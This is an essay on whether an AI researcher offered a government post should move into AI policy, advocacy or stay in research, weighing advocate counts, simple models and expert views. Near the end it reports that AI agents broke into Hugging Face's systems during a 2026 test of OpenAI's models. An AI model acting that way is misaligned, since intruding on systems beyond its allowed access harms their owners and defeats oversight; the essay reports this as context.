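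Security specialists are harder to do without. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, so banning a model's release until it passes its tests does little good if someone can steal it first. Biden's order required companies to report how they protected their weights. An official reading such a report needs to know what a capable intruder would try in order to judge whether the measures would stop one.

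Technical work can also make rules less burdensome. Companies resist outside audits partly because an auditor might leak their secrets. Steinhardt suggests secure enclaves, sealed areas of a processor where an auditor could test a model without being able to copy it. *Techies Wanted* gives the example of restricting the publication of weights, which would hamper researchers who study how models work inside. A platform that gave those researchers controlled access would undo some of the harm, so legislators could restrict publication with less damage to research. Such work only helps when the real objection is cost or secrecy, though. A chipmaker that opposes chip tracking because it would lose sales will still oppose it after an engineer has made it cheap.

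There has been little progress on other problems. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that regulators and independent groups still define, classify and report AI failures inconsistently. Engineers can help decide what a report should record, but getting dozens of organisations to use the same form mostly requires negotiators.

### An official who learned about fine-tuning

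The contractor also knew of influential policymakers who misunderstood basic facts about AI. Some didn't know what "open-sourcing" a model meant, and others didn't realise that many companies were trying to build agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own.

The contractor had heard a story about an influential policymaker who didn't know how little computing power it takes to fine-tune a model, which means training a finished model a little further on new examples. Fine-tuning takes a small fraction of the computing power used in the original training, so someone who downloads a model can cheaply train its safeguards away. After learning this, the policymaker apparently came to favour restricting the open release of some models.

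The story proves very little, because it is second-hand, the contractor doesn't name the policymaker, and nobody can check what else the policymaker heard at the time. People who want such restrictions have a reason to repeat it, and they would be less likely to pass on a story about an official who learned the same fact and didn't change their mind. The fact doesn't settle the question either, since cheap fine-tuning also lets a hospital or a small company adapt an open model to its own needs, which is a reason to keep models open. Even if the story is accurate, a conversation was enough to change the policymaker's mind, which supports briefing officials more than it supports becoming one.

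### Researchers and explainers

Designing a classifier that catches disguised training is research, and few people can do it. *Some talent needs in AI governance*, a summary of what employers in the field want, reports a particular shortage of technical researchers who can answer questions that are "not yet well-scoped." "Can we verify who is training large models?" was such a question until someone broke it into parts that an experiment could test. Both breaking it up and running the experiment took research experience.

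Many other posts mainly need someone who can explain the technology. Several experts told 80,000 Hours that one of the most useful skills is being a "bridge" between technical and policy people, and the review advises that explaining clearly often matters more than being at the frontier of research. It also reports that a bachelor's degree in computer science or a master's in machine learning is often highly valued in Washington. The contractor puts the technical requirement for think tanks at a computer science degree with a couple of AI classes, or a couple of years at a machine-learning start-up. 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give* says that for many government jobs, social skills, clear writing and the ability to brief busy people often matter more than technical skill.

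Because explaining posts require little technical knowledge, the case for moving into policy is stronger for a recent graduate and weaker for the researcher with the CAISI offer. Universities produce many thousands of computer science graduates a year. If most of them know enough for an explaining post, the shortage must have another cause, such as low pay, dislike of the work or not knowing that the jobs exist. The researcher is willing to take the post, but a willing graduate could do it almost as well and would have no research to give up.

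A policy specialist who had studied AI for some months might also be able to do this work. The contractor found that policymakers were missing some facts, but those facts would fit on a page. A couple of university classes take a term or two, and 80,000 Hours recommends an AI governance course that takes six days full-time. The specialist would already know how a committee works and when its staff will read a memo, while the researcher would have to learn this on the job. 80,000 Hours considers such political and bureaucratic skills as important as technical ones in most policy posts.

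The specialist would struggle with questions the course didn't cover. If a developer says that a standard test doesn't work on its new model, an official with a few months' study may have to take the developer's word for it, while one who has built such tests can ask to see the transcripts and may find that the testers set the test up wrongly. The researcher can also read new papers critically, which matters in a field where a year-old briefing may already be misleading. But her knowledge will start to go out of date once she stops doing research, and after a few years in government she may be relying on other people's summaries too.

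Neither 80,000 Hours nor the contractor compares researchers with retrained policy specialists, so choosing between them is a matter of judgement. An explaining post probably needs a researcher if the job requires regularly questioning experts who have reasons to mislead the government. For most other explaining posts, a policy specialist who has studied the subject and knows whom to call is probably good enough.

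### Does she have to change jobs?

Even when officials need a researcher's own knowledge, she doesn't necessarily have to join them full-time. Reuel and colleagues' position paper lists part-time ways to help, such as advising a government panel, spending a sabbatical in an agency, commenting on draft rules or joining a committee that writes technical standards. She can also stay in research and change her topic. Gargiulo and Kulp measured their chip at research organisations, and much of the work on the 2024 agenda is better suited to a laboratory than to a ministry.

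The best argument for working in government full-time is that advisers mostly answer the questions officials think to ask. Someone who works in the agency can spot an undefined term before the rule comes out, see confidential information that an outsider can't, and still be there when companies find a loophole. Part-time experts may also have divided loyalties. Standards bodies rely heavily on volunteers from industry, and Reuel and colleagues worry that companies will use this to shape their own obligations. An academic could help balance industry's influence without leaving her university, though the extra work might delay her tenure.

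But much of a full-time job may not use the researcher's expertise. *Techies Wanted* warns that in most executive-branch posts, much of the work would be irrelevant to AI risk. If an agency needed her knowledge only two days a week, her field would lose much less research if the agency borrowed her for those days than if it hired her full-time.

The evidence for a shortage is also weaker than confident claims about it suggest. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence on how well prepared governments are. They cite figures showing that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs in the US went into government, while over 65% went to companies. Those figures come from a 2017 publication and don't measure how many of these graduates governments could have used.

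80,000 Hours claims that there are far more open posts than qualified people, but its review gives no count. It also has an interest in the answer, since it runs a job board for such posts and its advisers sometimes help people find jobs or funding. It discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, which also funds work on AI risk. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, also paid for *Techies Wanted*, so the two main statements of the case aren't independent of each other.

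They may still be right. 80,000 Hours recommends both AI safety research and policy, so it has no obvious reason to favour either. It also talks to employers, so it hears early when they can't fill a post, though it is less likely to hear when a research team loses its best evaluator.

The researcher should therefore find out exactly what CAISI wants her to do. If she would be designing tests for unreleased models, the argument for going is strong, because few graduates or retrained lawyers could replace her. If she would mostly be briefing officials, she could suggest that CAISI hire someone with less research to give up, and offer to advise that person.

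## The case that political skill and advocacy are what is missing

A good test for dangerous models protects people only if developers have to run it. In *An Activist View of AI Governance*, Jason Green-Lowe (2025) argues that people worried about AI have plenty of ideas for such rules, but that far too few people are trying to get them passed. He writes about severe risks and the US Congress, which his group, the Center for AI Policy, lobbied to pass strict AI safety laws.

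Green-Lowe's argument starts from developers' incentives. A company that releases a risky model keeps most of the profit, while the public bears most of the harm if the model goes wrong. Understanding this better won't stop a company from releasing a model too early, but a law might. Passing a law takes political effort, because the companies will oppose it and legislators' staff are busy. He estimates that a congressional aide can spend about one constantly interrupted hour a year on any one AI proposal. In December 2024 he met with at least five congressional offices that were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers.

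Green-Lowe concludes that advocacy is the central task and that research only supports it. A study that makes each advocate slightly more effective does little good while only about sixty advocates can use it. Similarly, one surveyor helps a thousand carpenters a lot, but two people with a year to build houses shouldn't use half their labour for surveying.

Green-Lowe ranks work by its distance from developers' incentives. Officials who make and enforce rules are closest, followed by advocates who lobby them, people who draft bills, people who comment on other people's proposals, and people who write general studies of AI risk. An argument about where a bill should set a computing threshold counts as commentary, three steps further away than the officials' work. Yet the 2022 chip controls had enough political backing, and Nvidia still got round them within weeks because of where officials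 had set a threshold. Green-Lowe can accept this example, because he agrees that commentary helps once competent advocates are promoting a drafted proposal to politicians who listen. He thinks few AI safety proposals have got that far.

### Three or four researchers for every advocate

In 2025 Green-Lowe used the websites of US organisations working on AI governance, and sometimes LinkedIn, to sort their staff by job title. He counted fellows and policy analysts as researchers, and people in government relations, communications or engagement as advocates. He divided managers and support staff between the two groups according to what their organisation did. In full-time equivalents, he found 202.5 researchers and 55.75 advocates, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

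He left out technical alignment researchers, most professors and students, recruiters and fundraisers, and anyone who seemed to oppose all AI governance. He also left out the 22 staff of Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, and the ten staff of his own organisation, who he expected would soon lose their jobs. Adding Epoch's staff as researchers would raise the ratio of researchers to advocates to 4.0, and adding his own staff as advocates would lower it to 3.1. Three British organisations that he mentions employed 64 more researchers, whose work Americans can use too. Including them would raise the ratio to 4.8.

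Leaving out government employees is harder to reconcile with his argument, because he ranks their work as the most central. If a researcher he counted took a job at CAISI, the number of researchers would fall by one and the number of advocates would stay the same, even though she would be closer to the decisions that matter.

The result depends much more on how researchers spend their time. A think-tank analyst who briefs aides all week still counts as a researcher. Green-Lowe tried to allow for such work. He didn't measure how researchers spend their time, but supposed that they spend a tenth of it on advocacy and do it half as well as professionals, which lowers the ratio to about 2.8. If they spent 30% of their time on advocacy and did it equally well, the ratio would be only 1.2. He defends his lower figures on the grounds that full-time advocates can practise a pitch until it works and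 can afford expensive directories of congressional staff, while a part-timer may be flying in and taking meetings jet-lagged.

Green-Lowe hasn't published the list of people he counted, because some organisations prefer not to be known for working on AI risk. He offered to show it privately to people he trusted who had a good reason to see it, and said anyone could repeat the exercise in a few hours. Until somebody does, readers have to trust what he calls snap judgements about who works on AI governance. He also had a stake in the answer, because most large funders of AI safety work had turned his group down and the series began with an appeal for donations.

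Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) makes much the same case from Europe, and repeats the figure of 3.6 without a new count. Segerie runs CeSIA, a French think tank that does this kind of advocacy, and tells readers to discount the argument accordingly.

### What one more advocate would add

A field can have more researchers than advocates without having too many. That depends on how much one more of each would add, which a simple model can illustrate. Suppose that *A* advocates and *R* researchers together achieve:

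*A<sup>b</sup> × R<sup>a</sup>*

The exponents measure how strongly results respond to each group. If *b* is 0.5, doubling the number of advocates raises results by about 41%. Doubling the number again raises results by another 41% but takes twice as many new people, so each extra advocate adds less than the last. Because the two terms multiply, neither group achieves anything without the other. This fits Green-Lowe's rough formula, in which the value of governance work is the quality of the ideas times the power of the advocacy.

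One more advocate raises results by a fraction of about *b ÷ A*, and one more researcher by about *a ÷ R*. An added advocate is therefore worth *bR ÷ aA* times as much as an added researcher. For a fixed total number of people, results are highest when the two are worth the same, which happens when the ratio of researchers to advocates is *a ÷ b*.

| Exponents | Value of an added advocate, in added researchers | Best ratio of researchers to advocates |
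|---|---|---|
| *b* = 3*a* | 10.9 | 1 to 3 |
| *b* = *a* | 3.6 | 1 to 1 |
| *a* = 2*b* | 1.8 | 2 to 1 |
| *a* = 3.6*b* | 1.0 | 3.6 to 1 |
| *a* = 5*b* | 0.7 | 5 to 1 |

If results respond equally strongly to research and advocacy (both exponents at 0.5), turning one average researcher into an average advocate would raise results by about 0.6%. Turning 73 researchers into advocates, which would make the two groups equal in size, would raise results by just over 20%. But if results respond five times as strongly to research as to advocacy, the field already has too many advocates.

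Segerie thinks the field should have as many advocates as researchers, or even three times as many. These ratios correspond to the first two rows. Green-Lowe at one point supposes that a good advocate is worth ten good researchers, which would require *b* to be almost three times *a*. Neither has measured the exponents, which probably can't be measured.

Green-Lowe gives reasons to think another researcher would add little. One of his posts lists policy ideas that nobody has drafted or promoted, so new ideas may go unused too. When a reader complained that people overrate work far removed from practice, he replied that such work can have enormous leverage, but only if enough people use it. The first study of which curable diseases get too little attention could guide a million doctors and nurses, while the two-hundredth study of AI risk can help at most sixty advocates.

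Advocacy may have diminishing returns too. If an aide has one hour a year for a proposal, a second advocate asking for the same hour adds less than the first, unless the extra visits persuade the office to take more interest in AI. Some research makes advocates more effective. A policy advocate who replied to Segerie, and broadly agreed, pointed out that some messages put certain audiences off, and that corporate lobbyists use detailed data to decide what to say to whom. A study of which messages work would count as research in the model, but it might help sixty advocates more than several extra colleagues would.

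### Are the policies any good?

The model also counts every success as good. Suppose instead that a policy does good with probability *g* and an equal amount of harm otherwise. Expected results are then multiplied by 2*g* − 1. If *g* is 0.6, the multiplier is 0.2, and research that raised *g* to 0.65 would increase expected results by half. That is more than the field would gain by evening out the numbers of researchers and advocates when the exponents are equal. If *g* is 0.9, the same 0.05 increase adds only an eighth. If *g* is below 0.5, the multiplier is negative, so every extra advocate makes expected results worse.

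Green-Lowe is confident that *g* is high. He wants developers to get a second opinion, for example from an auditor or a regulator, before they release models that cost a billion dollars. He estimates that a strict version would cost the government $60 million a year and the industry $1 billion a year. He compares this with a 0.1% chance of preventing a billion deaths, which is worth $1 trillion if a life is worth $1 million. The 0.1% is an assumption, and the costs cover only running the scheme and complying with it. He considers other possible harms separately, such as driving companies abroad or protecting the largest ones from competition, and thinks modest rules would do little of either.

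Political will can also produce a law that addresses the wrong problem. 80,000 Hours gives the example of the American opioid epidemic. Voters wanted action, and Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018, but deaths kept rising through 2022. The laws mainly addressed prescriptions, but by then illegally made fentanyl was driving the increase. Green-Lowe chose to lobby Congress partly because it seldom repeals its laws, which makes a good AI law more valuable but a bad one more harmful.

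Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, fears that acting early will lock in bad rules. Segerie replies that if the chance of an AI takeover is about 50%, doing nothing is far more dangerous. How much Ball's objection should worry an advocate therefore depends on how dangerous she thinks AI is. Someone who thinks a takeover very unlikely will find Segerie's reply weak, and could reasonably want more research before supporting a strict law.

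### Political work as a craft

There is a case for political skill whatever the ratio of researchers to advocates. In its 2026 review of careers in the US government, 80,000 Hours holds that being able to build relationships matters as much as knowing the subject. Politicians can't become experts on everything they vote on, so they rely on people they trust to help them form their views. Earning that trust depends partly on knowing the subject, but also on being likeable, briefing people clearly and following up as promised. Newcomers to an unfamiliar part of Washington often have 20 or 30 informal chats before they find a suitable role.

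The review also says that carrying out a policy is often harder than thinking of one. Someone has to get the details right, deal with rival agencies and write language that will hold up. This supports Green-Lowe's view that ideas are not the main shortage, but it is as much a case for working inside government as for lobbying.

Technical people can still do this work. 80,000 Hours says that experience in industry or technical research is often more useful for getting into government than a generic policy background, and that people learn much about how institutions work once they are in the job. But it warns that mistakes in government can do serious harm. A well-meaning newcomer might tie AI safety to one political camp, give the impression that the risks are under control, or help to block a technology that would have done a great deal of good. A think tank can correct a misguided report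 far more easily than a government can reverse a harmful policy. 80,000 Hours therefore advises people to get training, build a network and learn from others' experience before they take on anything ambitious.

### When AI researchers trespass

A newcomer from a technical field may also be wrong about politics without knowing it. In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls experts "trespassers" when they pass judgement on questions outside their field. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won a Nobel Prize in chemistry and later made confident medical claims for vitamin C that most medical researchers rejected. Trespassers lack the other field's evidence, the skill to assess it, or both, and they often can't tell, because it takes some knowledge of a field to see what one is missing. Ballantyne thinks experts should therefore be much more modest outside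 their fields.

A machine-learning researcher is within her expertise when she tells a committee that a developer tested its model badly, but she is trespassing on someone else's if she tells the committee's staff which senators will support a bill. Many policy questions fall between these because they need evidence from several fields, and Ballantyne thinks trespassing is especially easy on such questions. Whether a testing law would make AI safer depends on how well the tests work, which she knows about, but also on how companies would respond, how courts would read the law and whether the agency could hire enough staff. Being right about the tests could make her overconfident about those other questions.

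Ballantyne also considers whether trespassing might be excusable when the other field has no relevant evidence, when the expert's own field settles the question, or when her skills carry over. The first excuse has some force in AI policy, because nobody has experience of regulating machines more capable than people. It has much less for ordinary political questions, such as how a bill gets through a committee, which people in Washington have studied and practised for decades. As for the third, a researcher who can criticise an experiment can probably learn to criticise an economist's study of compliance costs, but her training won't have taught her when to offer a compromise.

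Policy specialists can also make claims outside their expertise. Green-Lowe writes confidently that current training methods give models goals that are likely to diverge from human values, and that if nothing changes, most people will probably die after developers build superintelligence. Experts disagree on these questions about machine learning and the future of technology, and a career in lobbying doesn't qualify anyone to settle them. A researcher and a lobbyist who work together can catch each other's mistakes if each is willing to defer on some questions.

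### Hire specialists or retrain researchers?

If AI policy needs more political skill, people who already have it, such as lobbyists, organisers and former congressional aides, could provide it. Retraining machine-learning researchers as advocates is a separate proposal that needs its own argument. Green-Lowe would pay headhunters to recruit experienced political staff, but he also wants to move as many academic researchers as possible into advocacy.

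He argues that a sixth surveyor on a building site should learn carpentry even if that takes six months, because more houses will still get built that year. His conclusion follows from the model if the exponents are equal. In that case, an average researcher does more good by becoming an advocate as long as she is at least 28% as effective as the typical advocate. But a researcher four times as productive as her average colleague would have to be about 10% better than the typical advocate, which would be hard for a beginner.

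A reader of Segerie's post reached a similar view. He doubted that political will was the only thing missing, because today's safety practices might not be enough even if every company adopted them. But he suspected that a decent share of researchers below the top tier should move towards advocacy if they were competent at it and had an opportunity. Segerie replied that advocates need less skill than people assume and that there are plenty of opportunities.

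Green-Lowe also thinks advocates can easily avoid doing harm. An advocate should stay calm, ask questions, listen and be polite, and he reckons about four hours' training is enough to stop most people making remarks that sound partisan. But he says the best advocates are extroverts who enjoy getting to know strangers, and that people who choose research are rarely like that. An advocate also has to do much more than avoid harm to be worth a salary.

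Even professional communicators can misjudge what is safe to say. Transformer's 2026 article *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that the Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, who had spent decades in television and video, as its director of public engagement. They parted ways a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of Sherman saying on a podcast that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the wording. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but it suggests that four hours of training may not be enough.

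Before retraining, a researcher should also find out whether advocacy groups lack people or money. The Center for AI Policy closed in 2025 because it ran out of funds, leaving up to ten people with recent AI lobbying experience looking for work. A researcher who had retrained that year might have competed with them for the few paid posts, in which case the replaceability argument implies she would have added little. Senior posts may have been harder to fill, since Green-Lowe says experienced political staff with families and mortgages are reluctant to join a group that can't promise them several years' pay.

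Green-Lowe blames the lack of money on the funders, who he says are mostly academic researchers and evaluate grants too informally. A reader of his appeal for donations suggested that if nearly every major funder had turned the group down, they might have had good reasons that they didn't want to make public. A former employee later said that the group had hired too quickly and put people in roles that didn't suit them, though the employee also thought funders set the bar for advocacy too high. The closure is therefore weak evidence that funders undervalue advocacy in general.

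With enough money, safety groups can hire lobbyists as companies do. Green-Lowe counted 299 federal lobbyists working for Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024. A reader replied that several lobbyists at one firm had represented both OpenAI and a safety group, the CAIS Action Fund, that year, and that the company teams working specifically on advanced AI seemed less dominant than one would expect from the total. Green-Lowe answered that he had cited the number to show that the industry would notice any safety bill, and that total spending would measure influence better. A safety group that can hire the same firm as OpenAI may not need a machine-learning researcher to learn lobbying.

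Some campaigners think the field mainly lacks organisers. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that people worried about AI safety will never match the industry's money and influence unless they ally with groups that have power of their own. He expects those allies to care about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres more than about extinction. John Sherman wants ordinary people to make the case in their own communities. Someone who has organised a union or a parents' group would be better prepared for this work than a researcher or a Washington lobbyist.

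The commentator Anton Leicht objects that a popular movement might drop the severe risks in favour of causes that draw bigger crowds. He thinks the field's main assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could destroy both. If he is right, a respected researcher who becomes a campaigner risks losing the credibility that made officials listen to her. Segerie admits to feeling this pressure, since officials invite CeSIA to technical meetings partly for its reputation as a serious organisation. Segerie proposes that some people campaign in public while others advise officials in private. Under that arrangement, a well-known researcher would usually do better to keep her research post and give evidence when an advocate asks her to.

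## The case for staying in one's own field

The case for staying is that an able researcher should leave policy to others because nobody else can do her research. This applies mainly to research on *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. A law can delay a dangerous model, but the delay is wasted unless someone uses it to work out how to align the model. A law can also make developers build their models safely, but only if someone has invented a method for doing so. If no law can hold back dangerous models forever, the outcome will eventually depend on technical research, so the people who can do that research should do it.

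Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, similarly thinks the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development so that alignment research can keep up, as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. A donor's essay, *Where I am donating in 2024* (2024), also considers whether alignment research can keep up, but it recommends policy. It sees a "disturbingly high probability" that researchers will fail to solve alignment before superintelligent AI arrives, so it favours campaigns to slow development.

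Solving alignment takes both research and time, so the two sides can compare how much one person adds to each. Suppose that the research will take 6,000 person-years, that 600 people are working on it, and that dangerous models will arrive in eight years. The research will then take ten years, which is two years too long. If one average researcher leaves and nobody replaces her, it will finish about six days later. If she becomes an advocate and raises the chance of a two-year delay in dangerous models by one percentage point, she adds about seven days on average, so the choice is nearly even. If a researcher four times as productive left, she would delay the research by about 24 days. To make up for that, she would have to raise the chance of the two-year delay by more than three percentage points, which is a lot for one person.

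These numbers are invented, and they rest on the assumption that alignment is a fixed amount of work that people can divide among themselves. But some researchers think progress depends on a handful of extraordinary people, in which case an average researcher may not speed up the solution at all. Others think the field also needs many competent engineers to run experiments.

In 2022, one advocate of the research-first argument urged people starting their careers to try technical safety research for a few months before ruling it out. Only 100 to 200 people were then doing it full-time. A reader objected that even fewer people, perhaps 25, were doing applied work on government AI policy, and doubted that any careful count would exceed 75. The advocate accepted the point and softened the article.

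An extra person usually adds less to a crowded field. If a field's results grow with the logarithm of its headcount, one more person adds an amount proportional to the field's importance divided by its headcount. With 150 people in research and 25 in policy, research would have to be six times as important as policy for one more researcher to add as much as one more policy worker.

In May 2023 the same advocate abandoned the original conclusion. Policy now seemed more tractable and alignment less so, and the advocate therefore argued that most people early in their careers should try to contribute to AI governance. The exceptions were people with outstanding research talent or a very strong fit for something else, which may well include the researcher with the CAISI offer.

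Policy is also less neglected than it was. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, Stephen McAleese estimates that the AI safety field grew from about 400 full-time staff in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025, when nearly as many people did non-technical work as technical work. If so, research now needs to be only slightly more important than policy for an extra researcher to add more than an extra policy worker. But the estimate uses different definitions from the figure of 25, and many of the non-technical staff do research, so advocates may still be scarce.

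### Ben Pace and Richard Ngo on where large wins come from

In 2018 Ben Pace and Richard Ngo, who both wanted to reduce the risk of human extinction, held a public debate in Berkeley about whether people should go into AI policy. Ngo later wrote up both positions in *Some cruxes on impactful alternatives to AI policy work*. Pace endorsed Ngo's summary of their main disagreements as broadly accurate, but Ngo gave his own side more space. Pace also said he had thought about policy careers for no more than 20 or 30 hours.

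Pace based his case on the idea that impact is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that a few extreme cases account for most of the total. Wealth, for example, is heavy-tailed because the richest people have so much more than everyone else. Pace claimed that the impact of small groups has become much more heavy-tailed since the industrial revolution, so people who want to do good should learn to use strategies whose results vary enormously. He thought policy was a poor place to find large wins or to learn to look for them.

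Ngo agreed that success had become more heavy-tailed but doubted that impact had. If Facebook hadn't become the leading social network, MySpace would have, and the result would probably have been only somewhat worse. In a global market, a small difference in quality can bring a company a huge fortune while making little difference to anyone else. This replaceability argument also applies to research. If another laboratory would have found the same safety method six months later, the discoverer has only given the world the method six months sooner. That could be very valuable if dangerous models are close, but it is worth much less than the method itself.

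Ngo also thought governments were unusually good places to achieve large successes, because they are big and can compel people to act. He credited them with driving the eradication of smallpox, the development of space technology and the creation of the internet. These achievements don't show that one more adviser can do a great deal, since hundreds of people influence the same decisions and some of them push in the opposite direction.

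More specifically, he hoped for a crisis. He expected that in a few decades, AI systems less intelligent than people would cause mass unemployment, security breaches or some other shock. Governments would panic, and advisers who had spent years preparing proposals would gain influence. He took the idea from the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote that what governments do in a crisis depends on "the ideas that are lying around".

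Much of the disagreement was about which part of the problem was harder. Ngo thought researchers would probably find a technical solution, but that most solutions would need careful oversight, and he put the chance of getting that oversight at roughly 50%. Pace thought a solution improbable but expected developers to implement it well if someone found one. The chance of success is the chance of finding a solution multiplied by the chance of using it properly, so raising one helps more when the other is high. Suppose Pace put these chances at 20% and 90%, and Ngo put them at 70% and 50%. Only the 50% is Ngo's own figure, and the rest are illustrative. For Pace, one more percentage point on the chance of finding a solution would raise the chance of success by 0.9 points, while one more on the chance of using it properly would raise it by only 0.2. For Ngo, the gains would be 0.5 and 0.7 points.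 Two people can therefore agree about their talents and still choose different careers.

Pace was probably too confident about implementation. A company that could build a safe model as cheaply and quickly as a dangerous one would presumably choose the safe one. If the safe one took six months longer, a company afraid of its rivals might not. Every later developer would also have to use the safe method. Even then, an aligned model may help someone who wants to build a weapon. Decades passed between the invention of some nuclear safety measures and their adoption.

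Some of what has happened since 2018 supports Ngo. The American chip controls of October 2022 changed what Nvidia could sell to China, which few research papers could have done. But in December 2025 the president approved sales to China of a chip far above the original threshold, which undid much of the work of anyone who had spent years on the first rule.

Shocks also arrived sooner than Ngo expected. In 2026, during a test of OpenAI's models, a group of AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A Korean post, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), describes the break-in and a statement in which 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support ways of controlling the pace of automated AI development. Anyone who had worked on such methods since 2018 would have had something to offer, while someone who starts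 learning policy now may still be a novice when officials decide.

Pace could point to the field's record, which suggests that being correct has helped less than Ngo hoped. Ngo had listed being correct among his movement's advantages, remarking that it "usually helps". But Leicht observed in *Powerless Predictions* (2025) that forecasters of AI progress had been right about a lot, while the people doing policy work had recently won little of substance.

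Pace's own advice is also hard to follow because luck is hard to tell from skill. *Playing in the dark* compares this kind of work with poker, where luck outweighs skill until players have played about a hundred thousand hands, and notes that humanity will see powerful AI emerge only once. If a few efforts account for most of the impact, there are few successes to learn from, and some of those were probably just luck. High-variance strategies are also attractive only if failures do little harm. This is a reason to be more cautious in policy than in research, because a failed law may do harm for decades, while a failed experiment usually wastes time and money.

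### Keeping the research post and giving advice

A more moderate view is that the researcher should keep her job and advise officials when they need her. She would then have to decide what kind of adviser to be. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, the closing chapter of *The Honest Broker*, Pielke (2007) argues that scientists can choose how they engage with politics and that their choice affects science as well as policy. He describes four roles they can take.

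A *pure scientist* would publish her test for dangerous models and leave others to decide what to do with it. Pielke doubts that many such people exist, because research funders expect useful results. A *science arbiter* answers questions that science can settle, such as how often the test misses a dangerous model. An *issue advocate* tries to narrow the options, often to one, for example by supporting a bill to make the test compulsory. An *honest broker of policy alternatives* clarifies the options or adds to them. She might explain the likely effects of making the test compulsory, leaving it voluntary, or holding developers liable for harm instead.

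Pielke considers open advocacy essential to democracy, but he objects to the *stealth issue advocate*, who presents a political preference as a scientific finding. Suppose a senator asks the researcher whether a model is too dangerous to release. Her tests can show what the model can do, but not how much danger the public should accept in return for its benefits. If she just says yes and lets the senator think science has settled the matter, she has become a stealth advocate, perhaps without noticing.

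Pielke also thinks it is very hard for one person to be an arbiter or an honest broker on a heated issue, because everyone has biases and hardly anyone knows everything relevant. Committees with official standing and good connections to policymakers do both jobs better. A researcher who advises on her own will therefore tend to drift into advocacy, which he calls the most common role. She may not have much influence either. *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, a review of his book in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that so many people now advise governments, and governments employ so many more technical staff, that "the voice of the individual scientist is lost in the din".

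Some scholars doubt that honest brokers can be as neutral as the name suggests. 4S's *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* prefers the political scientist Charles Lindblom's idea that all analysis serves some group's interests and analysts should admit it. A "thoughtful partisan" takes a side but tries to help people solve a problem together instead of narrowing their choice. This may suit AI policy better, because someone who thinks AI could kill everyone and someone who thinks that is science fiction will disagree about which options are worth considering.

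Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, describe part-time advising in *Tech policy is only frustrating 90% of the time* (2024). They write that most of the time their dealings with policymakers have no discernible effect, but when they do make a difference, it is much bigger than anything they can achieve through academic work. Pace was looking for this kind of heavy-tailed impact, but expected not to find it in part-time advising.

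Their examples are mostly modest. Kapoor testified to the New Jersey Assembly about four bills on deepfakes. With colleagues, they checked six government proposals and voluntary codes against a list of 100 things a developer could disclose about its models. Together, the six required 43 of these disclosures but were often too vague about how developers should report them, so the group drafted an example of a proper report. They also answered a federal agency's request for comments on open models, drawing on a paper that Meta, Mozilla and others cited in their own responses. Narayanan was about to help teach an AI course for around 18 congressional and agency staff.

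None of this shows that a law changed because of them, and they explain why it is hard to tell. Researchers cite the papers they use, but officials rarely say where they got an idea, and an idea may take years to have any effect. Their claim that the rare successes outweigh their papers is therefore a judgement based on their own experience. The 90% in their title is a figure of speech, but if one engagement in ten did make a difference and each took a week, that success would have to be worth more than ten weeks of research. They also have colleagues who specialise in policy and work closely with a Princeton office in Washington. A researcher in an ordinary computer science department would have to find the right official and the right moment by herself.

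Green-Lowe, the lobbyist who counted more than three governance researchers for every advocate, would say most of this is too diluted to matter. In his view, part-timers don't practise enough to get good at persuading people. He suggests that researchers ask themselves which officials they have personally talked to this month, and whether any of those officials changed their mind or promised to do something. Recommendations posted on a website seldom reach an official. A staff member will at least skim a response to a request for comments, but anyone with the power to decide may not.

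The hearing and the course would do better on his test than the written comments. But the test can miss the slow effects that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, such as an aide remembering a distinction from the course when drafting a bill two years later. It also measures advocacy, while a science arbiter mainly needs to be good at the science, which a researcher practices in her laboratory. If a committee asks her how often an evaluation misses dangerous models, it hardly matters that she has never perfected a pitch. Green-Lowe's objection is much stronger against a researcher who visits Washington twice a year to win votes.

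An inexperienced adviser can also do harm. A reader commenting on *The invisible side of AI governance* warns that when only three or four people in a government matter on an issue, one bad briefing can end everyone else's access to them. Because the meeting is private, nobody outside it will know what went wrong or correct it. A part-time adviser is therefore least likely to do harm when a specialist who knows the officials asks her to come, tells her what they need and goes with her.

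### When AI does much of the research

All these arguments rest on the premise that research depends on people, which is becoming less true. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it entirely on its own, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

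According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. To get this figure, Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks from its internal records into categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. Claude "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a general instruction while people supervise. The 26% figure is rough because Claude models were rating Claude's contribution.

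Some outside evidence also points to acceleration. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that tests models, found Anthropic developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

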